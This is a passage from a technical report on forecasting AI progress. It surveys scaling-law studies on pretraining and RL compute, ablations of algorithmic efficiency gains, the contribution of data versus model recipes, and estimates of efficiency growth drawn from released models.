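where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. *LLMs on the Line* used more than 6,000 checkpoints, saved copies of models at different points in training, to find out what changes this curve. Its team trained models of about 420 million parameters from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time, and added public models for comparison.

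Architecture had little effect on the curve. Mamba, which works quite differently from a transformer, fell on almost the same curve as Llama when both were trained on the same text. Changing the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, had a minor effect. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset moved it slightly. One group of public models departed from the expected curve even though their data had not changed, possibly because they share parameters between their first and last layers, but nobody tested that explanation.

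This helps a forecaster who predicts loss from compute and then task performance from loss. If the architecture changes, the forecaster may need a new curve for the first step but can keep the old one for the second. New data can invalidate both curves. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also says that loss corresponds to capability across scale, architecture and tokenizer as long as the pretraining data stay fixed, but developers now rarely keep them fixed.

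The choice of pretraining data can also change how a developer should divide compute. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that, in models of particle physics, a different pretraining set moved the best allocation from an even balance between parameters and data to one that strongly favoured data. The choice of dataset may matter less for web text. Porian and colleagues got almost the same exponent on two web datasets, 0.50 and 0.52, although they tuned their settings on only one of them.

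### From loss to test scores

The loss-to-loss curves describe loss, which changes more smoothly than a test score. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mamba never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve throughout. A model can assign steadily more probability to the right answer for a long time without its score improving, because the score rises only when the right answer becomes more likely than the wrong ones.

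*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that performance scales reliably. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple curve to fit closely. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to judge.

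Small changes in setup could also reverse a conclusion. Researchers who compare models trained on different data need a common text on which to measure loss, and there is no obvious choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. Models trained on the RedPajama corpus looked better than models trained on C4, another web corpus, at the same loss on C4 text, but the C4 models looked better when loss was measured on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal came entirely from changing the text used to measure loss.

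Sometimes the shape of the curve changed too. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in another group's. Both groups trained models on C4, but their architectures, question formats and numbers of answer choices differed. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second group's data only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was visible over Gadre's wider range.

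The BoolQ case is a reason not to treat 39% as a fixed property of language models. The figure describes one collection of tasks and one way of measuring them, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome many of the difficulties. It also concerns single tasks. An average over dozens of benchmarks can rise steadily while the individual scores change erratically, but a forecaster who cares about one ability, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, can't rely on that average.

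### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining. For reinforcement learning, the largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate R followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

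R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has been reached, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the largest run, B was about 1.7, which means the model has made 98% of its total gain by the time compute reaches ten times C_mid, and the next tenfold increase can add at most 2%. In pretraining, by contrast, every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining removable loss at any scale, based on the exponent of 0.178 that Pearce and Song give for Chinchilla's loss. The sigmoid holds for one model and one set of training problems, so its ceiling is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Still, the sigmoid makes it plausible that a first large increase in RL compute gives a boost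 that further increases can't repeat.

Changes that raise the ceiling therefore matter more than changes that make the curve steeper. Model size had a large effect. Scout, a sparse model from Meta's Llama 4 family, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and passed its performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Longer reasoning and larger batches also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first, so a developer who compared short runs would have rejected both. Other choices mainly affected speed, including how the software normalizes rewards, averages the training signal over answers, and schedules work so that fewer chips sit idle.

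Whether a choice affected the ceiling or only the speed sometimes depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues added higher numerical precision in the model's last layer to an early version, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. They later combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Without the precision fix, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but Scout did worse. Most of the other reversals left the ceiling roughly unchanged and reduced only the speed. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the precision fix will have the same effect in a different recipe.

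Once the recipe was fixed, early results predicted later ones well. The team fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. For Scout, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. The fitted ceilings from three repeated runs of the same recipe differed by at most about 0.03, so the errors in these forecasts were close to the ordinary noise between runs.

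The result depended on using the right formula. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500 lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The team reasonably chose the sigmoid partly because it had worked better on their own data, but a forecaster facing an unfamiliar training method would have to choose a formula before seeing how the curve ended.

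These extrapolations are also much shorter than the one OpenAI made for GPT-4, going only two or three times beyond the fitted data within a single run. They work only for stable recipes. The team's starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers had grown so long that the software cut them off. The pass rate on familiar held-out problems can also mislead, since runs with small batches kept improving on those problems after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks.

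*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) is designed to test each fitted law separately at ten times the compute used for fitting, then use the laws to configure one run at a hundred times the fitting compute. That run can show whether performance meets the forecast, but not whether another configuration would have done better, because testing the alternatives at that scale would cost too much.

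### Fitting the stages together

Developers choose how much to spend on pretraining and RL together, so a useful law would include both. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, fitted one for chess, where experiments are cheap and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL they obtained

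R = f(L) + g(N, D)·log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. f is the value of R at C_ref, and it was almost always higher for models with lower loss. g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It was larger for models that had seen more pretraining text and slightly larger for bigger models.

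The effect of RL therefore depends on pretraining, which is another interaction between inputs. If the chess law also held for frontier models, a forecaster who measured the return to RL on one base model would underestimate it for a successor pretrained on more text.

The best mix of pretraining and RL also changed with the compute budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. At small budgets, adding pretraining helped more than adding RL, because RL achieved little with a weak starting model. A trend fitted to total compute at a constant mix would miss this change even if nothing else in the recipe changed.

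The measured benefit of RL also depended on the choice of score. RL clearly improved success on the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of finding the solution at least once in 16 attempts, and extra pretraining often improved that measure more. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it raised the probability of some correct moves that had been very unlikely, but also of some wrong ones.

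Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to chess, but they tested only one model size, so we can't tell whether the effect of size also holds for mathematics. The law also covers only the part of the RL curve before it levels off. On easy puzzles, the estimated gains shrank because the stronger models already had nearly perfect scores.

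*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits a joint law for pretraining and repeated sampling, which uses inference compute to answer the same question many times. With sampling included, the best pretraining recipe uses more text per parameter than Chinchilla's. This law and the chess law each link pretraining to one later stage. The chess law has no term for inference compute, although its results for 1 and 16 attempts suggest that the best split between pretraining and RL depends on the number of attempts.

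### From small experiments to the frontier

The largest model that Porian and colleagues trained used about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, and the chess study extended its law to 10^21. Frontier runs use around 10^26 FLOP, more than a million times the compute of Porian's largest. A single small experiment can prove that a kind of failure happens, such as a nearly perfect fit having the wrong slope, but it can't show how large that failure would be in a frontier model.

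Small experiments can either exaggerate or miss the problems with a recipe. The errors in Kaplan's setup fade as models grow, because the last layer becomes a negligible part of the total and any fixed warm-up eventually becomes short enough. A developer whose smallest test models are already large might never encounter these errors. RL instabilities can appear after a recipe has looked healthy for thousands of GPU-hours, so small experiments would miss them.

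Model size matters less for findings about which parts of a forecast depend on which parts of the recipe. For example, architecture has little effect on loss-to-loss curves in models of 420 million parameters. Nobody has shown that this holds at 10^26 FLOP, but it gives a developer a specific result to test. The developer can train a new series of small models for each new recipe, as OpenAI did before GPT-4, and look for points that fall off the expected curve. Such departures can be informative, as Porian and colleagues found when their loss curve extrapolated well only after they had tuned the settings for each model size.

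Outsiders rarely have the data to do this, and even those who have it can't use the method to forecast far ahead. In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed the recipe first and then measured its curve. A forecast for three years ahead depends on recipes that don't exist yet, so the forecaster also has to estimate how much better they will be and whether the improvement will be as large at frontier scale as in a small test.

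## Experiments that separate the sources of efficiency gains

Forecasters usually measure how much a new method helps by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the old method's training compute to match the new method. If the old method needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^20, the gain is 3. This puts a new architecture, a better optimizer and a larger chip budget on the same scale.

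The standard assumption is that each method has one gain, which is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function of compute instead. The old method with C FLOP matches the new method with C/f(C) FLOP, and f(C) is the gain at that point. Suppose both methods have the same loss floor, and that their removable losses are A₁·C^(−a) for the old method and A₂·C^(−b) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

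f(C) = k·C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant that depends on A₁, A₂ and b. If a and b are equal, the gain is k at every scale, and one small test is enough to find it. If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing with compute. An improvement of the second kind is scale-dependent, and a test on small models will understate what it does for large ones.

### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which kind of improvement had made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and ran ablations, replacing one component at a time with an older or simpler version. They tuned the learning rate for each variant and measured how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

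| Component | Older or simpler version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the nonlinear step inside a layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalization (rescaling that keeps signals in a workable range) | After each step | Before each step | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
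| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes alone doubled efficiency. The team then reversed the changes to the activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule all at once, which gave a model close to the original 2017 transformer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The separate gains from the LSTM to the modern transformer multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

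Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern training recipe are suited to one another. If you put a Model T engine into a modern car, the car will probably run worse than a Model T did, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved. For the same reason, adding up the gains from separate ablations will overestimate total progress.

The size of the overlap is uncertain because the 1.33 and the 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the separate gains come from tests at one size. When the team also used individual training runs to measure the combined changes, the modern transformer's advantage over the 2017 version was 2.7 rather than 1.33, much closer to the predicted 3.55. Its advantage over the LSTM was 5.9.

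To find out whether the gains grow with scale, the team trained transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to each family. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The modern transformer and LSTM values give f(C) an exponent of 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the modern transformer's advantage. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a total loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a stricter threshold of 4.4.

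The two transformers had such similar exponents that the team treated the changes between them as independent of scale. That is reasonable over the range they tested, but small differences in the exponents add up over a long extrapolation. With exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, the same formula gives an efficiency gain that roughly doubles between 10^16 and 10^24 FLOP.

The optimizers also produced nearly parallel curves, although training with SGD was less stable. This suggests that AdamW's advantage doesn't change much with scale, at least among models of up to 29 million parameters. We can't infer from this comparison whether the advantages of the many newer optimizers would hold at the frontier.

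### From eight GPUs to the frontier

The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the team had to extend its curves far beyond them to estimate the gains at the compute budgets of notable 2023 models. The team also added the gain from replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text with Hoffmann's. They calculated this gain without training any models, by assuming Hoffmann's loss formula was correct and working out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule.

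This gain varies less regularly with scale. The team's formula gives about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.1 at 10^18, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. A developer who compared the two rules at 10^18 FLOP would have seen almost no reason to switch. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before they adopted Hoffmann's, but for many historical models, outsiders don't know what rule the developers followed.

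In the team's reconstruction, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM reaches a factor of 3,360 by 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the new allocation rule contributes 3.7. Everything else contributes about 2.6, mostly from sparse mixture-of-experts models. Because the gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, which add. On that measure, the two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and the new allocation rule, make up 88% of the total.

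That percentage applies to the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, not to all historical progress. The team was trying to explain a 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from released models, so a factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. Some of it could come from better data and tokenizers, which the team left out of the total because the published estimates were too uncertain.

Different versions of the paper also give different totals. An earlier version put the total by 2023 at 6,930, and Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives that figure. In the current version, the transformer's measured advantage at a loss of 5.3 is 7.9, up about a quarter from 6.28, while the extrapolated total is down by about half. The team had extended its LSTM experiments to larger models between versions, which may have contributed, but extrapolating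 that far would have magnified any small change in the slopes.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this sensitivity. When they made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger and kept the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing the curve inside the measured range, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in these tests, so the conclusion that scale matters is much more secure than any particular total.

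The fits have R² values of at least 0.98 and stated errors of at most 0.001 on the exponents, but as with Kaplan's law, these statistics don't account for the most likely source of error, which is how well the researchers tuned each model. For one LSTM, turning off dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training) reduced the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done little of this work for LSTMs. Better tuning might improve the LSTM's slope and shrink the transformer's extrapolated advantage.

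Small experiments also miss techniques that are difficult to run on small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes an earlier experiment whose team chose algorithms that kept reappearing across model families. The team left out full mixture-of-experts models because they were too hard to implement and test with the compute available, and it relied partly on the literature to decide which algorithms depended on compute. Gundlach and colleagues likewise took their mixture-of-experts estimate from other papers and treated it as a constant gain of 2.

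That constant may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Other improvements may shrink as compute grows. Forethought also cites research claiming that filtering training data helps at small scale but eventually does harm, so with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

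### The choice of baseline

Scale dependence makes the rate of algorithmic progress hard to measure. Suppose a developer trains the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year and changes nothing else. In an earlier version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the efficiency of these models would seem to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer, a growth rate of zero.

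Both measurements are correct. The gain over an LSTM grows because LSTMs use larger compute budgets less efficiently, but that doesn't help a developer who has already switched to transformers. As compute grows, measured improvement over an old baseline can therefore continue at a steady rate for years after researchers stop finding new improvements.

The distinction matters mainly if growth in compute slows. Forethought used the earlier version's figures to compare growing compute with fixed compute. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress since then would look much slower still.

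This is evidence for some version of world C in the earlier example, where the gains from everything else also depend on compute growth. The evidence is limited because it concerns pretraining loss and much of it is extrapolated from tiny models. Nobody has measured a comparable curve for reinforcement learning on language models. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, partly because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

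Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. That would soon undermine a fixed cap, which is one reason the proposal would also restrict research on algorithms. If much of the historical fall came from ever larger training runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research.

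The opposite policy, letting compute grow while trying to hold back algorithms, would be harder to enforce because more compute makes scale-dependent improvements easier to find as well as more valuable. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly implemented one would now beat an LSTM so easily that somebody would soon notice.

That argument also makes the past a weaker guide to progress at fixed compute. If every level of compute has its own set of useful algorithms, then progress at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence of how much researchers could find at 10^27. Forethought concludes that scale dependence could lower or raise a forecast of progress with fixed compute. The forecast should be lower if the future resembles the past once we correct the historical rate, and higher if larger budgets make a richer set of improvements available.

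### Data or models

These experiments compare losses on the same text, so they can't show much about the effect of better training data. Some people who train models think that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. They point out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions similar to those in benchmarks. On this view, newer models do better because they have been trained much more on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks test.

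The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3 also had more data, and no controlled test supports the argument. The natural test is to train old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. In 2026, researchers did this with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They chose a representative recipe and dataset for each year, from GPT-2 and OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) to OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered web dataset).

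They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they varied model size to find the best balance between parameters and training text. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length. Loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset most resembled it, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

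At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 times, or a factor of 1.51 per year, while newer model recipes gave 3.7 times, or 1.24 per year. This suggests that data contributed more, at least for small models and these benchmarks.

The researchers concluded that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and found that additive fixed effects for dataset and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. But their estimates of compute savings don't multiply as independent gains would. Changing the data and the recipe together gave a gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give about 44. Either the two gains overlap, as the architectural changes did in the LSTM comparison, or they are smaller at the lower compute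 levels where the new combination matches the old one. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the remaining variation in scores is noise.

Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. This is probably because the benchmarks tested knowledge of ordinary English prose more than knowledge of patents. The datasets might have ranked differently on a test of coding or scientific problem-solving.

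The researchers doubt that the result holds for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many improvements to model recipes also don't change a small model's compute-equivalent gain, because they are meant to keep training stable or make it practical on thousands of chips. The experiment therefore shows almost no gain from these changes, although some of them are necessary for training a frontier model.

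Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison of datasets, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but the researchers who ran the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. The studies used different datasets and tests, so the difference between threefold and twelvefold doesn't prove that data matters less at larger scale.

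Crediting data with whatever Gundlach's reconstruction leaves unexplained would also be a mistake. The reconstruction and the 22,000-fold estimate behind it both measure progress in loss, and better data may improve loss less than it improves task performance. Data could therefore have a large effect on benchmark scores even though the reconstructed contribution of other changes is small.

The 2026 experiment mostly tested better selection from the same public web pages. It did not test synthetic data, examples written by experts or newly collected sources, which developers now use heavily. The amount of useful text available limits the gains from selection. If most of the past gains came from selection, a forecaster who extends them assumes that some other source of data will produce gains at about the same pace once selection no longer can.

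### Gains between successive models

The debate over scale dependence matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, even though the supply of chips hardly grows. Models of this process often depend on a ratio called r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. Progress accelerates if r is above some threshold and tapers off if it is below.

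If past efficiency gains partly came from growing compute, then r is too high for a world where compute has stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the error is probably small. He thinks AI companies measure progress between one model and the next, which leaves little time for compute to grow and inflate the gain.

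He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose mixture-of-experts training improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If, years after its discovery, a researcher credits it with the full fourfold gain, that figure includes a large benefit that came from scaling up compute.

Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates from the scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The apparent efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. Matching the smaller model would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with the 2025 algorithms, so the corrected gain is 2.5.

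Because r depends on a growth rate, the comparison should use logarithms. The logarithm of 2.5 is about three-quarters of the logarithm of 3.3, so the correction reduces r by about a quarter. That is much smaller than the correction for a comparison with LSTMs, but it could still decide the outcome if r is close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that efficiency progress is close to the threshold in one such model, and that its rate is the largest source of uncertainty about the result.

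Davidson is right that a recent baseline removes most of the distortion. But his conclusion about the size of the error rests on a guess about how companies calculate their gains, which he bases partly on rumours of tenfold yearly improvements. The corrected figure also still comes from a period of growing compute. Training the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget shows how well they work at that scale, but researchers may have needed larger experiments to discover them.

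He asks companies to publish the comparison at equal compute, which would require only one extra, smaller training run for each generation. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its pretrained models had improved over time in perplexity, a measure that falls as loss falls. The record shows the total improvement, but not how much came from better algorithms and how much from larger budgets. Without the equal-compute runs, outsiders have to estimate the contribution of each from the models that companies release.

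## Estimating each input's contribution from released models

Outsiders know when most models came out and how they did on some tests, and they can often estimate the training compute. If a 2023 model matches a 2021 model with a hundredth of the compute, efficiency has apparently improved tenfold a year. Researchers with data on many models can fit the earlier equation, y = a + b·ln C + g·t, in which a year of progress in everything except compute is worth as much as multiplying compute by

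e^(g/b)

A small error in b, the return to compute, can change this number a lot. With g = 0.3, the result is about 4 times a year if b is 0.22 and about 12 times a year if b is 0.12. Many of the disagreements over these estimates are therefore about the value of b.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results from about 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves. Their dataset covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's publication date, parameter count, training data size and loss on at least one of three standard text collections. They used at most three models from any paper, because models from the same paper tend to share their errors.

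They adapted Hoffmann's scaling law so that parameters and training text go further each year:

L = A/(N·e^(ut))^α + B/(D·e^(vt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is time in years. If u is 0.5, a model built a year later performs as if it had 1.65 (e^0.5) times as many parameters. Compute is proportional to N·D, so compute efficiency grows at a rate of u + v.

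The team compared about 90 versions of this formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3.

A similar rate, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives the 22,000-fold gain that the ablation experiments were meant to explain. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, probably because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for such a comparison. Compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which is slightly under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

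They also divided the improvement in performance among the inputs. The effects in their formula interact, as irrigation and fertiliser do, so they used Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. (In the farming example, irrigation adds one tonne or three depending on the order, so its Shapley value is two.) They attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to better methods. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, they attributed only about 7% to better methods. Shapley values are a reasonable way to share credit, but they don't measure how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

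The fit gave a fairly stable estimate of total improvement over time, but not of how that total divides between the parameter and data terms. Neither term's improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero. When the team refitted the formula to random resamples of the dataset, one term's improvement tended to rise whenever the other's fell, while their sum was positive about 95% of the time.

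The data also couldn't show whether efficiency gains depend on scale, because versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over time predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred version. The team estimated the transformer's efficiency gain at 7.2 times, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, assuming that switching from older architectures lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. Gundlach's reconstruction, which lets the advantage grow with scale, gives a much larger factor of 352.

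### When bigger developers use different methods

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can bias the result in either direction.

Suppose a small developer trains with 1 unit of compute this year and 10 next year, while a large one trains with 10 and then 100. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and methods everywhere improve by 6 points a year. The true efficiency gain is 10^(6/10), or 4 times a year. An analyst who sees only the scores, the compute and the dates would get these results:

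| Large developer's methods | Small developer's scores | Large developer's scores | Fitted points per tenfold compute | Fitted points per year | Estimated efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points better | 40, then 56 | 52, then 68 | 12 | 4 | 2.2 times |
| The same | 40, then 56 | 50, then 66 | 10 | 6 | 4 times |
| 2 points worse | 40, then 56 | 48, then 64 | 8 | 8 | 10 times |

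If the large developer has better methods, the analyst mistakes some of their effect for a return to compute and underestimates how much methods contribute to the yearly improvement. If it has worse methods, the analyst underestimates the return to compute and overestimates progress in methods. The equation fits all four scores exactly in every row, so the analyst can't detect the bias by checking the fit.

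It is unclear which case is more realistic. Developers with the most data may also have the best engineers, but Whitfill notes that a developer with good enough methods can lead without using much data, while a rival with worse methods has to compensate with scale.

Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho's study and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers' methods vary, which he had to assume.

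He also offers some evidence about the direction of the bias. In controlled experiments, where methods can't vary with dataset size, the exponent on training data is about 0.37, while Ho's team estimated about 0.04. If selection bias caused the whole difference, they overstated the growth rate of data efficiency about ninefold. The same correction would reduce an overall threefold annual gain to about 13% a year.

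Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the difference could have other explanations. About 80% of Ho's models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which Ho's team found it hard to tell Hoffmann's exponents from Kaplan's much smaller ones. The team's preferred formula also has no loss floor, which can make an exponent look smaller, although they got very similar exponents when they added one.

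Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since accepted the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The essay keeps the central estimate of 3× a year but widens the interval to 1.5× to 64×, calculated from updated data.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on a fixed text also misses most of what post-training adds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability from benchmark scores instead, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted

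score = σ(s·(y − d))

to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Here y is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and s sets how quickly the score changes around that point. The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so the researchers could study how capability relates to each of them afterwards.

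To estimate efficiency, they wrote each model's capability as

y = b·ln C + q

where q is the quality of the recipe. They estimated b within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that shared a recipe and differed in compute. This avoids much of Whitfill's problem, because one developer used the same methods throughout a family. The average b was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

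The estimate is 5 times a year using the first Llama family, 4 using Llama 2 and 20 using Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. The method also assumes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic get the same return to compute as Meta did, which nobody outside those companies can check.

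Other ways of analysing the data gave different answers:

| Method | Estimated efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| b from Llama families, most capable models | 6 times |
| b from Llama families, models with the best recipes | 9 times |
| b from all models together, ignoring dates, most capable models | 2.7 times |
| Compute and time in one regression | 20 times |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 times (median) |

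The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low, because a fit that ignores dates counts the effect of better methods as an effect of compute. Adding time to the regression should help, but it gives 20 times a year, which implies a b of only about 0.12. If the true value is near the Llama average of 0.168, models with more compute tended to have worse methods than others of the same date. Whitfill's comparison of exponents also suggests this, but the evidence is weak because the Llama 3.1 family alone has a b of 0.12.

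Estimates of annual efficiency gains from direct comparisons between models ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and a single pair of models can give an implausible estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The more likely explanation is that the two developers used compute differently.

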